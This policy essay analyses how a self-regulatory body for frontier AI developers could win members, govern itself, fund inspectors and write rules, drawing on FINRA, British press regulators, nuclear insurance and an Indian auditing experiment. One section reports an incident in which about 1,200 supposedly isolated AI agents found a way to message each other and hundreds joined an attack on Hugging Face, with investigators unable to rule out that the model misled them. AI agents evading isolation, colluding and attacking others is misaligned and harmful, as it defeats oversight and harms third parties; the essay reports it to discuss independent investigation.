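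An SEC rule exempted certain exchange members from joining FINRA, even when they traded elsewhere for their own account. Some large high-speed trading firms relied on this exemption until the SEC narrowed it in 2023. If membership depended on a compute threshold, AI developers could similarly avoid joining by training models just below it.

If membership in an AI self-regulator were compulsory, developers that stayed out would lose access to the American market, which few could bear. The obstacle is getting Congress to require membership. If it won't, it could copy the SEC's earlier system, in which a firm could either join the self-regulator or answer directly to the government. This works only if the government agency is at least as strict as the self-regulator, since careless developers would choose the agency if it were short of staff.

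### Legal protection

Under the first version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, a developer whose model or application was certified by a state-designated private body would have had a complete defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, unless its misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, notes that the defence would also have covered businesses using the certified product. It gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable.

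Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents claimants' lawyers, argued that the immunity was unnecessary if a certifier's standards were good, because a court could already treat compliance with them as evidence of reasonable care. If the standards were poor, it argued, the immunity would harm victims by blocking their claims. Three advocacy groups added that the defence would have remained available while the Attorney General was removing a certifier's designation. According to the committee's analysis, Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier itself.

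The industry also opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another technology association, Chamber of Progress, were against it even though their members stood to gain the immunity. The Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were vague and that industry was excluded from the certifying bodies. TechNet wanted California to use established standards organisations instead. Some companies may also have feared that a voluntary certificate would become compulsory in practice.

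The bill's author agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a claimant could rebut with evidence. The bill still stalled that year, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to return with a different kind of legal protection. Under the law that passed in 2026, an audit counts only as evidence.

Broad immunity from liability is a bad way to encourage developers to join. It most benefits the developers most likely to cause harm, and it gives them less reason to be careful once certified. Section 34 gives members of a recognised British press regulator protection from punitive damages alone. Offering AI developers the same protection would be a weaker incentive than broad immunity, but victims could still get compensation.

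### Children's privacy safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from enforcement by the regulator, not from lawsuits by people it has harmed. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can approve private programmes that check how websites and apps handle data about children under 13. A company that follows an approved programme's guidelines counts as complying with the FTC's own rule, and the programme normally deals with lapses first.

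Few organisations have found it worthwhile to run such a programme. The FTC has approved seven since 2001, and six remained in 2025. The agency estimates that the rule covers several thousand businesses. It is harder to tell how many of them take part, because the programmes did not have to publish lists of the companies they certify until the FTC changed its rules in 2025.

The incentive to join is fairly weak. A company can obey the rule without joining a programme, and the FTC brings only a few cases a year. Google and YouTube paid $170 million to settle one in 2019, but penalties that large are rare. The FTC has also had to watch the programmes themselves. Aristotle, one of the seven programmes, left the scheme in 2021 after FTC staff raised concerns that it was not monitoring its members properly.

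A safe harbour might work better for frontier AI than for small apps, which can reasonably hope that the FTC will never notice them. A regulator with a dozen AI developers to watch would examine all of them, including OpenAI.

### Government contracts

Thomas's idea of limiting federal purchases to developers that follow approved standards has a precedent in cloud computing, where companies generally need a security authorisation under a programme called FedRAMP to sell to federal agencies. Developers want the government's business. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1, and Google offered its own for 47 cents.

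In the invented example, federal contracts worth $50 million a year in profit would cut the late entrant's threshold from 80 to 30 percent. Thomas expects early joiners to shape rules that later become permanent, which would give developers a reason not to wait.

But the condition would have little effect on a developer that sells mostly abroad or gives its models away. It might also fail when the government most wanted a product. A defence agency that needed the best available model for finding software vulnerabilities would be reluctant to give it up just because the developer had left a standards body.

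Some developers may not want to give officials more leverage over them. Axios (2026) places Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the centre of "high-stakes fights" with the Pentagon and the White House over how the government should use AI. A company in that position could worry that officials would use a purchasing rule to win an unrelated dispute.

### Insurance and the nuclear example

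US nuclear operators come closest to full membership of a body that no law requires them to join. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March. INPO sets performance standards and sends teams to inspect plants. Every US commercial reactor operator belongs to it.

Insurance helps keep nuclear operators in INPO. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to plants and the cost of replacement power. It requires INPO membership for cover and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Because federal rules require operators to insure their plants, an operator that left INPO would have trouble meeting its licence conditions.

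Reddy, writing on Substack about insurance and AI liability, argues that INPO emerged partly because operators realised that someone else's negligence could cost them money. After a major accident at any nuclear plant, every operator must help to pay the victims through a "retrospective premium".

This charge was probably a minor motive in 1979, when the maximum was only $5 million per reactor. The utilities had more reason to fear that the government would shut all their plants after a second accident. The maximum has since risen to more than $150 million per reactor, which gives each operator a much stronger financial reason to care how the others behave.

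Frontier developers also have a common interest in preventing a catastrophe, since one caused by any of them could lead to a ban on all of them. But they compete for the same customers, whereas most utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so the utilities lost little by sharing safety information and could pass much of the cost on to customers. A utility also wanted insurance for its own expensive plant. An AI catastrophe would mostly harm other people, so developers have less reason to insure against it unless the law would make them pay for that harm.

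*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies, meaning that the companies it insures would own it and share its losses. The insurer would enforce safety standards, organise peer review of incidents and pool money for safety research. The paper argues that lawsuits are not enough, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements instead of an expert investigation of what went wrong.

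Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* gives the much older example of a mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which insured houses against fire and encouraged owners to build in brick. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead cites motor insurers, which fund an institute that rates vehicle safety and want its ratings to be accurate because they pay the claims. A verifier hired by a developer does not have the same incentive to be accurate.

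An AI mutual would have few members to share a loss. The United States has about 95 reactors, so the retrospective premiums could raise around $15 billion. If an AI mutual had five equal members, a $10 billion loss would cost each of them $2 billion, and the company at fault might be unable to pay. Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums. Developers would probably avoid such a large commitment unless a law required them to carry insurance, though the mutual could then be a good inspector.

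### What developers did when they had a choice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides the best evidence on what makes developers join a voluntary scheme, because most leading developers had to decide whether to sign it within a few weeks in 2025. Signing reduces paperwork and gives a company more certainty that it complies with the AI Act. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that does not sign must show compliance another way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

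By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the EU's AI code of practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral (Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025)). Anthropic also signed. Meta had refused by 18 July (MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025)). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security (Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025)). That chapter contains the duties on safety frameworks, so those duties were evidently not what kept xAI from signing the whole code.

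The largest developers have not changed their positions since. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, down from 28 in April. Eight small organisations had disappeared from the list and one had joined. xAI had still signed only one chapter, and Meta, Nvidia and the big Chinese developers remained absent.

Meta did sign a different EU code in July 2026, on labelling AI-generated content, as did nearly 200 other organisations (MLex, *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations*, 2026). Meta signed only days before the labelling duties became enforceable, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Its revenue was $56.31 billion in the first quarter (PPC Land, 2026), so a maximum fine could approach $7 billion if the rest of the year was similar.

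Meta may have signed the labelling code because that code asks much less of a company than the general-purpose code, not because a penalty was close. It stayed out of the general-purpose code even after the Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying duties. Companies are fined for breaking the AI Act, not for declining to sign a code, so a company with enough lawyers can stay out and comply in its own way.

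Major AI developers readily join a scheme when membership places almost no burden on them. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised internal controls, independent audits and review by a board-level committee, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcement. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force, which would be a much better test of the six companies' support.

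### Who would resist an American body

Meta is the clearest opponent. In May 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, joined Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks in persuading the White House to shelve an executive order on powerful AI models, according to Semafor. OpenAI supported the order. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the order disclaimed any mandatory authority, so it was mild. The White House released a version of it on 2 June.

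In mid-August Zuckerberg called Trump to raise concerns about a national AI regulator, The Next Web reported, citing Politico. The options then under discussion were a body like FINRA and a voluntary ratings scheme like Hollywood's. A week earlier, Zuckerberg had proposed that Meta's independent board approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check whether releases met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This would give Meta a second opinion, but it would not hold the company to the same rules as its competitors.

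Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, raised a more commercial objection, telling Axios that some companies hoped the government would create "regulations to their advantage". Nvidia has its own interest, because it sells chips to the whole industry and benefits when more companies train models. It also led the drafting of an incident-reporting scheme for the Open Secure AI Alliance. Companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and the alliance would look for recurring failures. The alliance was founded in July and had more than 120 members within about a week, but not Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

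xAI is harder to place. Musk helped to stop the May order, then praised Hassabis's proposal in July and signed the White House commitments in September. His company might join a body that concentrated on catastrophic risk, as it did in Europe, but his record does not suggest that he would accept a strong one.

Developers of open-weight models fear rules that assume a company can control or withdraw a model after release. In July, Nvidia and Meta signed an open letter against "premature restrictions on open models", as did Google and OpenAI (PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang's first-ever post on X is in defense of open access* (2026)). SAFA's founders and critics therefore do not split neatly over open weights. Meta, which had paused its open releases, said in August that it would resume them.

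Thomas would deal with foreign and open-weight models through the American companies that supply them. A cloud host could offer a closed foreign model only if the self-regulator had certified that version for American use. The supervisor would test open-weight models at public expense and keep a register of those it cleared. A business that deployed one would have to attest that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. Thomas admits that determined individuals would get around these rules, but expects the rules to cover most business use.

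Thomas would not let Chinese developers join. Foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances they would need for the most sensitive tests, and he thinks Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules. Chinese developers might not want to join anyway. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Fortune (2026) describes as a rival to American-led governance. In the long run, Thomas favours Google's idea that each country should test its own developers' models and recognise other countries' approvals.

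### How developers differ from newspapers

| | British newspapers in 2013 | Frontier developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | About ten national publishers and many local ones | Perhaps a dozen |
| Support among the largest | National publishers opposed the recognised system | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want common standards; Meta opposes a national regulator |
| Alternative body | IPSO, which opened in 2014 | SAFA, if it launches; the Open Secure AI Alliance for incident reports |
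| Free-speech objection | Strong | Weak for safety tests, stronger for limits on publishing weights |

The prospects for AI look better in most respects than they did for the British press. A regulator would have few companies to persuade, and some of the largest already say they want one. Stan reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally sought a body with federal oversight. By contrast, no large British newspaper group wanted a regulator on Leveson's terms.

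The free-speech objection is also weaker. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon does not involve regulating the opinions people publish. But in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US federal appeals court held that computer source code is protected speech. Courts have not settled whether that protection extends to model weights, but open-weight developers could argue that it does, especially if they needed a private body's approval before publishing a model.

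IPSO gave newspapers an alternative that made it easier to stay outside the recognised system, and SAFA could do the same for AI developers. If SAFA launched without state recognition and worked tolerably well, its members could tell Congress that the problem was solved. They would also have contracts, staff and procedures that they would not want to replace. Their earlier support for federal oversight makes them less likely to resist recognition, but companies sometimes withdraw such support once they control the alternative.

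### Would three founders bring in the rest?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could make membership more attractive by joining at the same time. Each would lose less from a delay if the other two faced it too. If their business customers or insurers came to expect membership, a developer outside the group might lose sales. There are only a dozen companies to recruit, so three founders would be a much better start than Impress had with its 40 small publishers.

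But companies that stayed out would also benefit from the founders' restraint. Suppose the founders all delay their releases for testing, and the late entrant in the invented example earns an extra $20 million from customers who do not want to wait. Joining would now cost it $110 million, including those lost sales, so it would be no better off joining even if it were certain to be penalised for staying out. The founders might eventually decide that they could not afford to keep delaying.

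Experience in Europe gives little reason to expect the others to follow. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the general-purpose code, but more than a year later Meta still had not. SAFA's founders also expected to start without Meta, according to Li.

A high market share among members would also be less reassuring in AI than in the press. A regulator whose newspapers had 90 percent of readers would give most people harmed by the press somewhere to complain, but even if SAFA's members had 90 percent of AI customers, a company outside it could still release a model that helped someone attack a power grid. Three founders could start a self-regulator and write rules that others might adopt. Congress would probably have to make membership compulsory, as it did for broker-dealers in 1983, to bring in the last few developers, who might be the most dangerous.

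## Who governs the body and who pays for it

If Congress forced every frontier developer to join a self-regulator, the reluctant ones would have a strong reason to weaken it from the inside. Firms can gain control of their regulator in at least five ways.

| Route | How firms use it | Usual safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Board seats | Industry directors vote together against strict rules or penalties | A majority of directors from outside the industry |
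| Appointments | Firms choose outsiders who are likely to agree with them | A nominating panel that the firms do not control |
| Budget | Firms threaten to leave, or refuse to pay more | Compulsory fees, settlements lasting several years, reserves |
| Staff | Inspectors go easy on a company that might hire them | Competitive pay, and a waiting period before they can join a firm they inspected |
| Rulebook | Firms draft the rules or can veto changes | A final say for an independent board or a supervisor |

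Board seats get the most attention because they are easy to count. It is much harder to detect an inspector being lenient towards a company she hopes to work for, since she may not admit it even to herself.

### FINRA's board

FINRA's board has 22 seats, with 10 reserved for industry governors, 11 for public governors and one for its chief executive. (Thomas counts 12 public governors.) The public governors hold half the seats, one short of a majority. If they disagreed with the industry governors, the chief executive could produce a tie by siding with industry.

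Member firms elect seven of the industry governors. Small firms choose three, mid-size firms one and large firms three. A committee of the board can nominate candidates, and anyone else who qualifies can stand with the support of 3 percent of the firms entitled to vote. The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public governors from the committee's list. Governors serve three-year terms and normally no more than two in a row.

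FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) reports 156 large firms and 2,847 small ones in April 2026. Each elected governor therefore represents either 52 large firms or 949 small ones, which gives a large firm's vote about 18 times the weight of a small firm's. One argument for this weighting is that large firms employ many more brokers. But a similar rule in an AI body could leave a start-up with almost no influence compared with Google.

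A public governor must have no current material business relationship with a broker-dealer or a self-regulatory organisation, but may have had one in the past. The 11 public governors include a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a former chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, and two former heads of the SEC division that oversees trading. People with these backgrounds know where firms hide their problems, but they may also share the firms' view of what counts as a problem.

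The chair of FINRA's board, Scott Curtis, is chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James. The board re-elected him in June (FINRA, 2026). The British Charter, by contrast, bars serving editors from the board of a recognised press regulator.

FINRA also relies on its members' knowledge when it writes rules. Its chief executive, Robert Cook, told members in May that their input was "the only way that this model really works" (FINRA (2026)). To stop one group from dominating, FINRA limits who can sit on its advisory committees. For example, FINRA's *Special Notice* (2026) allows at most half the members of the over-the-counter trading committee to come from market-making, the business of standing ready to buy and sell a security.

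### FINRA's money

FINRA expects operating revenue of $1.62 billion and operating expenses of $1.22 billion in 2026, according to its budget summary (FINRA, 2026). About $1.09 billion of the revenue comes from regulatory fees, which depend on a firm's income, its trading volume and the number of brokers it employs. Another $420 million comes from charges for services such as registration and exams. Stock exchanges and other regulators pay most of the remaining $114 million for work FINRA does on their behalf.

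FINRA charges firms fees on a published scale, so they cannot negotiate their own bills. It must file any change to the scale with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) says that the operating budget excludes fines, which came to $77.6 million in 2025. FINRA therefore does not need fines to pay its staff, and it can expel a firm without worrying about the lost fees.

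FINRA also has a reserve of $2.3 billion, which it built mainly by selling its stake in the Nasdaq stock exchange between 2000 and 2006. It aims to hold at least one year's spending. Few new regulators could start with a similar reserve.

FINRA's board still has to choose between spending money on oversight and returning it to members. FINRA refunded $50 million of its 2024 fees and $100 million of its 2025 fees, and its staff fell from about 4,200 to 3,700 during 2025. It attributes the refunds to unexpectedly high trading and the staff cuts to a drive for efficiency. Both explanations are plausible, but the industry governors who vote on such decisions work for firms that receive the refunds.

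### Impress and IPSO

Impress has kept publishers out of its appointments and gets most of its money from elsewhere. An independent panel chose its first board, as the Charter requires. Its first large grant from the Mosley family's trust was worth £3.8 million over four years. A fixed grant gives the donor little leverage until it comes up for renewal, when Impress has to persuade the same donor again.

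An AI self-regulator that sought funding from philanthropists would face an extra difficulty because Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the largest donors to AI safety work, were early investors in Anthropic.

IPSO is less independent of newspaper publishers than the makeup of its board suggests. Seven of its 12 directors, including the chair, have no connection with the industry. But publishers control the Regulatory Funding Company, which collects their fees and agrees IPSO's budget. A committee of the company writes the Editors' Code, and IPSO needs the company's consent to change some of its own rules. Publishers that lost a vote on IPSO's board could still limit its budget and decide which code it enforced.

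The five-year funding settlement of 2024 makes it harder for publishers to use the budget as a threat during its term, but it doesn't reduce their control over the code. A self-regulator for AI with an independent board would have the same weakness if a developers' committee kept control of the thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

### Why the Law Society had to separate its two jobs

For most of its history, the Law Society of England and Wales both represented solicitors and regulated them. It lobbied ministers on their behalf, wrote their rules, and investigated clients' complaints about them. By the early 2000s, it had long handled complaints slowly and poorly. Sir David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, reviewed legal regulation for the government and in 2004 recommended that professional bodies separate the two jobs.

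Having one body both represent and discipline solicitors can cause trouble even if nobody is corrupt. Solicitors who pay for a body to defend their interests will complain if it spends their money on prosecuting them, and its leaders need those solicitors' votes. Clients also have little reason to trust the body when it clears a solicitor it represents.

The Law Society set up the Solicitors Regulation Authority in 2007, and the Legal Services Act of that year made it a legal duty to separate the regulation of solicitors from their representation. Parliament made a new ombudsman responsible for complaints about poor service. The Legal Services Board now requires a majority of non-lawyers on the Authority's board and approves the annual fee that solicitors pay. The Authority became a separate company only in 2021, and it still belongs to the Law Society's group.

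Thomas's original idea of turning the Frontier Model Forum into a regulator would raise the same problem if the Forum continued to represent its members. Founding a new body would be easier than spending 14 years splitting up an existing one.

### The Gujarat experiment

Most of the evidence on who should pay an inspector comes from anecdotes about scandals. The best exception is a two-year pollution experiment in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment, which the researchers ran with Gujarat's environmental regulator at 473 industrial plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

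The researchers left 240 plants to choose and pay their own auditors as usual. For the other 233 they changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants under the usual system reported paying 24,000 on average, less than a proper audit cost.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning.
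- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the usual system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For soot and other fine particles, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants complied, while the engineers' checks found 59 percent over the limit. Some auditors had probably taken no measurements at all.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

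The basic lesson applies to AI evaluators whom developers choose and pay. But the size of the effect may differ, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other industries.

The four changes were introduced together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a plant could undermine random assignment by bribing its auditor if nobody checked the readings. A government that adopted only the central pool might get much less than an 80 percent improvement.

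Checking is also harder in AI than in pollution control, where an engineer can measure soot from the same chimney a week later and compare the two numbers. Spot checks would work for test scores, because a second evaluator can rerun a test of whether a model finds software flaws. They would work much less well for overall verdicts, because whether a developer's safeguards are adequate is partly a matter of judgement, and two honest evaluators may disagree.

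Random assignment is also somewhat less effective when there are few companies. The experiment drew on about 40 auditing firms in its first year. If four evaluators rotated among three developers, each would soon audit the same developer again and might want to stay on good terms with it. Finally, the plants had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the study. Honest audits of AI developers would change little unless a regulator was willing to act on them.

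### When one of three payers leaves

The small number of developers matters even more for the budget. If *n* members share a budget equally and one leaves, the body loses 1/*n* of its income. To replace the money, each remaining member must pay 1/(*n* − 1) more than before.

| Members paying equal shares | Income lost if one leaves | Increase for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 50% |
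| 12 | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| 3,200 (about FINRA's membership) | 0.03% | 0.03% |

FINRA's members pay unequal shares of its revenue. A firm that pays only the minimum annual fee, which is $1,200 according to *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike* (Barnes, 2026), contributes less than 0.0001 percent. The largest firms pay far more than the average, but none of them could force FINRA to close by leaving, and a firm that left would have to give up most of its business.

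If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic funded SAFA equally, any one of them could put a third of its budget at risk by leaving. Even if none of them threatened to leave, SAFA's managers might hesitate to publish a damaging finding about a company that paid a third of their salaries.

A reserve equal to a year's spending, which FINRA aims to hold, would let SAFA cover the loss of one founder for three years. That is long enough to find other members or cut costs gradually. But the founders would have to fund the reserve in advance, which would reduce their own power.

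### Thomas's levy

Compulsory membership would stop developers from leaving, but they could still argue over how much each should pay. Thomas hopes to avoid such disputes by charging the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Congress would set minimum and maximum rates as a percentage of computing spending. The self-regulator would propose its budget within those limits, and the supervisor would approve it. For example, a rate of 0.1 percent on $300 billion of spending would raise $300 million a year.

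A developer could not avoid the levy by resigning from the self-regulator, and the levy would also apply to foreign and open-weight models that run on American machines. The minimum rate matters most, because it would prevent the industry from persuading a friendly supervisor to underfund the self-regulator.

The levy would dilute each developer's influence over funding less than Thomas suggests, because the big suppliers of computing power are not neutral. Google trains frontier models as well as renting out computing power. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large one in OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI also run their own data centres, so the levy would have to cover the computing power that a company supplies to itself. Much of the money would still come from a few companies with an interest in the outcome, and the protection against their influence would come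 from the legal duty to pay.

### Independent governors and a double vote

Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them, so neither a developer nor a president could dismiss one for an unwelcome vote. He wants people with judgement and political skill, and does not think they need to be famous scientists. They would be more like activist investors, who buy shares in a company to force changes on it.

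This would make it easier to find candidates, which matters because so many AI experts have ties to a developer. FINRA's test of independence would rule out anyone with a current consulting contract, and a sensible version for AI would also exclude people who own shares in a developer or run a laboratory that depends on a developer's grants.

Thomas's method of choosing the independent governors is more doubtful. A nominating committee with an independent majority would nominate candidates, who would each need the support of majorities of both the industry and the independent governors. The supervisor could veto the winner. Thomas argues that this would produce independent governors whom the industry respects. But it would also let the industry reject anyone it expected to be tough.

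Under the double vote, the independent governors could even lose their majority. Suppose a board has seven independent governors and five from industry. If three independent governors reach the end of their terms, and three of the industry governors vote against every proposed replacement, the industry then has five votes to four. Congress could prevent this by keeping governors in office until their successors arrive, or by letting the supervisor fill any seat that stays empty for more than a few months. It would be simpler to drop the industry's veto and follow the British Charter, which gives publishers none.

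The first independent governors would need a different procedure, because there would be nobody to approve them. Thomas suggests that Congress name them in the statute or set up a selection committee that includes civil society.

### Competing with AI salaries

FINRA spent $1.14 billion on pay and benefits in 2025, including severance, or roughly $300,000 per employee. Its chief executive receives $3.6 million in salary and bonus. At Thomas's estimate of $1 million per engineer, a self-regulator would pay 200 engineers $200 million a year. That is about a sixth of FINRA's operating expenses, and the industry could easily afford it.

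Higher salaries alone would not close the gap, because AI companies also pay in shares. FINRA admits it cannot match the share awards some financial firms offer, and shares in a fast-growing AI developer can be worth far more than a salary. A self-regulator could not let its inspectors keep such shares, so someone who left OpenAI to inspect it would have to sell or give up theirs. Many of the best candidates would refuse the job, and some who accepted would expect to return to a developer later.

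Thomas would rely on permanent staff who report to the board, and expects them to become loyal to the self-regulator. Developers would lend employees to its committees to keep the technical rules up to date, but an engineer on loan would return to an employer that must follow the rules she helped write. Thomas does at least separate the staff who design tests from those who enforce the rules.

He also proposes that each developer appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the self-regulator to sign off on evaluations. They would have direct access to its board and a qualification they could take to another employer. A safety officer who could lose that licence would have a personal reason to resist pressure from managers, much as an accountant does.

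### OpenAI's credits and METR's inquiry

In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that METR took no payment. METR did accept free use of OpenAI's models and spent roughly $400,000 in credits during the inquiry.

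The investigators needed the credits because they had more than 70,000 messages and files and some 1,300 very long records of agents' work to analyse. They relied heavily on AI to read them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack. As TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) points out, the same company supplied the tool, was the subject of the investigation and funded it. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

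Credits are less worrying than cash, since METR could not use them to pay salaries. METR's dependence on OpenAI's goodwill is a bigger problem. Wijk and colleagues write that METR needs strong relationships with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They admit that these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Their admission is direct evidence that an honest investigator can feel pressure from a company that has not paid it.

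A self-regulator could remove much of this pressure. Fifty inquiries a year at $400,000 each would cost $20 million, less than 2 percent of FINRA's operating expenses. The regulator could buy the computing power itself and, where confidentiality allowed, use a competitor's model to read the records. If it had a legal right to enter, it would not depend on the company to invite it back.

### Are government agencies any better?

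Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, argues from the history of finance that a self-regulator can be only part of AI regulation. Writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, he worries that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors but harms the public. His colleague Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, adds that companies can use safety as a "moat" to keep competitors out, and wants workers and civil society to have a say.

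Conservatives make a similar complaint. The Washington Examiner earlier argued for abolishing FINRA, calling self-regulatory organisations opaque and unaccountable. Its *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) recalls that argument but concludes that such an organisation may suit AI.

Thomas replied to this kind of criticism in his first proposal, *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, published in Lawfare. He argues that every form of regulation risks capture, including the present one, and that a self-regulator would at least give the government and outsiders a formal part in a process that now happens through lobbying.

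Making the regulator a government agency does not guarantee its independence. In 2010 the US Interior Department's inspector general reported that a federal inspector had examined one company's offshore oil platforms four times while negotiating a job with that company. His agency both collected revenue from oil companies and policed their safety, a conflict much like the Law Society's. The government broke up the agency after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that year.

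But the reply answers only part of Steele's criticism. An oil company that captures a federal inspector breaks or evades rules meant to keep them apart, whereas a self-regulator gives companies board seats and a part in drafting rules from the start. Outsiders also have a better chance of discovering problems at a federal agency, because it must answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which does not apply to FINRA.

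The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes dividing the work among several specialised private bodies, such as one for cyber risks and one for biological risks, each under an existing federal agency. The bodies would audit one another, and the public could compare their performance. Developers would then have more regulators to win over, though the same dozen companies would probably pay for all of them.

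Steele's position is compatible with Thomas's July plan, which keeps a government supervisor above the self-regulator. Developers would have to capture both bodies to escape oversight, which is harder than capturing one unless the supervisor has so few engineers that it relies on the self-regulator for all its information.

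## Who writes the rules and how far the state may delegate

Even a supervisor with few engineers can refuse a self-regulator's rules. In the United States, FINRA drafts the detailed rules for broker-dealers and must submit them to the SEC under section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act.

### One FINRA rule from draft to approval

Brokerages must inspect their branch offices regularly. For years that generally meant visiting in person. In November 2017 FINRA asked for comments on letting firms do some inspections remotely, but little happened until the pandemic closed offices. In November 2020 FINRA filed a temporary rule allowing remote inspections, which took effect immediately. It filed a longer-term version in 2022, withdrew it, and filed a revised one in April 2023. The SEC approved the revised version that November as a three-year pilot, and firms could take part from July 2024. State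 securities regulators and lawyers for investors had resisted making remote inspections permanent, according to InvestmentNews' *State regulators, PIABA back Finra against claim it's unconstitutional*.

FINRA could act quickly in 2020 because section 19(b) lets minor or uncontroversial changes take effect on filing. A disputed change takes longer:

1. FINRA's staff draft the text, often with advice from committees of members, and its board votes on it. For an important change, FINRA usually asks for comments before it files anything.
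2. FINRA files the text with the SEC, which publishes it and invites public comment.
3. Within 45 days of publication, the SEC must approve the rule, reject it or open proceedings on whether to reject it. The SEC can extend this to 90 days.
4. If it opens proceedings, the SEC must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension.

If the SEC misses the deadline for deciding on a self-regulator's proposed rule, the rule counts as approved. Congress added this default in 2010 to protect self-regulators from an agency that never answers. It would be riskier in AI, because an understaffed supervisor could let a weak safety rule through by missing a deadline.

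The SEC must approve a rule that is consistent with the Act, even if its officials would have written it differently. It can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules after its own public consultation, though Thomas notes that it rarely does.

### How a regulator can order a rule

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the American power grid. Utilities, large customers and other groups vote on each draft, which normally needs two-thirds of the weighted vote before NERC's board adopts it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can then approve the standard or send it back. FERC cannot write its own standards, but it can order NERC to propose one on a particular subject.

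In April 2013, someone shot at the Metcalf electricity substation in California and disabled 17 transformers. FERC did not order NERC to propose a physical security standard until 7 March 2014, almost a year later. The order then worked quickly. NERC had 90 days and took 77, and FERC approved the standard that November.

The Federal Power Act lets FERC take "such action as is necessary or appropriate" to make NERC comply with an order, so Thomas overstates FERC's weakness in arguing that it can't impose consequences if NERC responds inadequately. But if NERC keeps sending back poor drafts, FERC can't replace them with a standard of its own.

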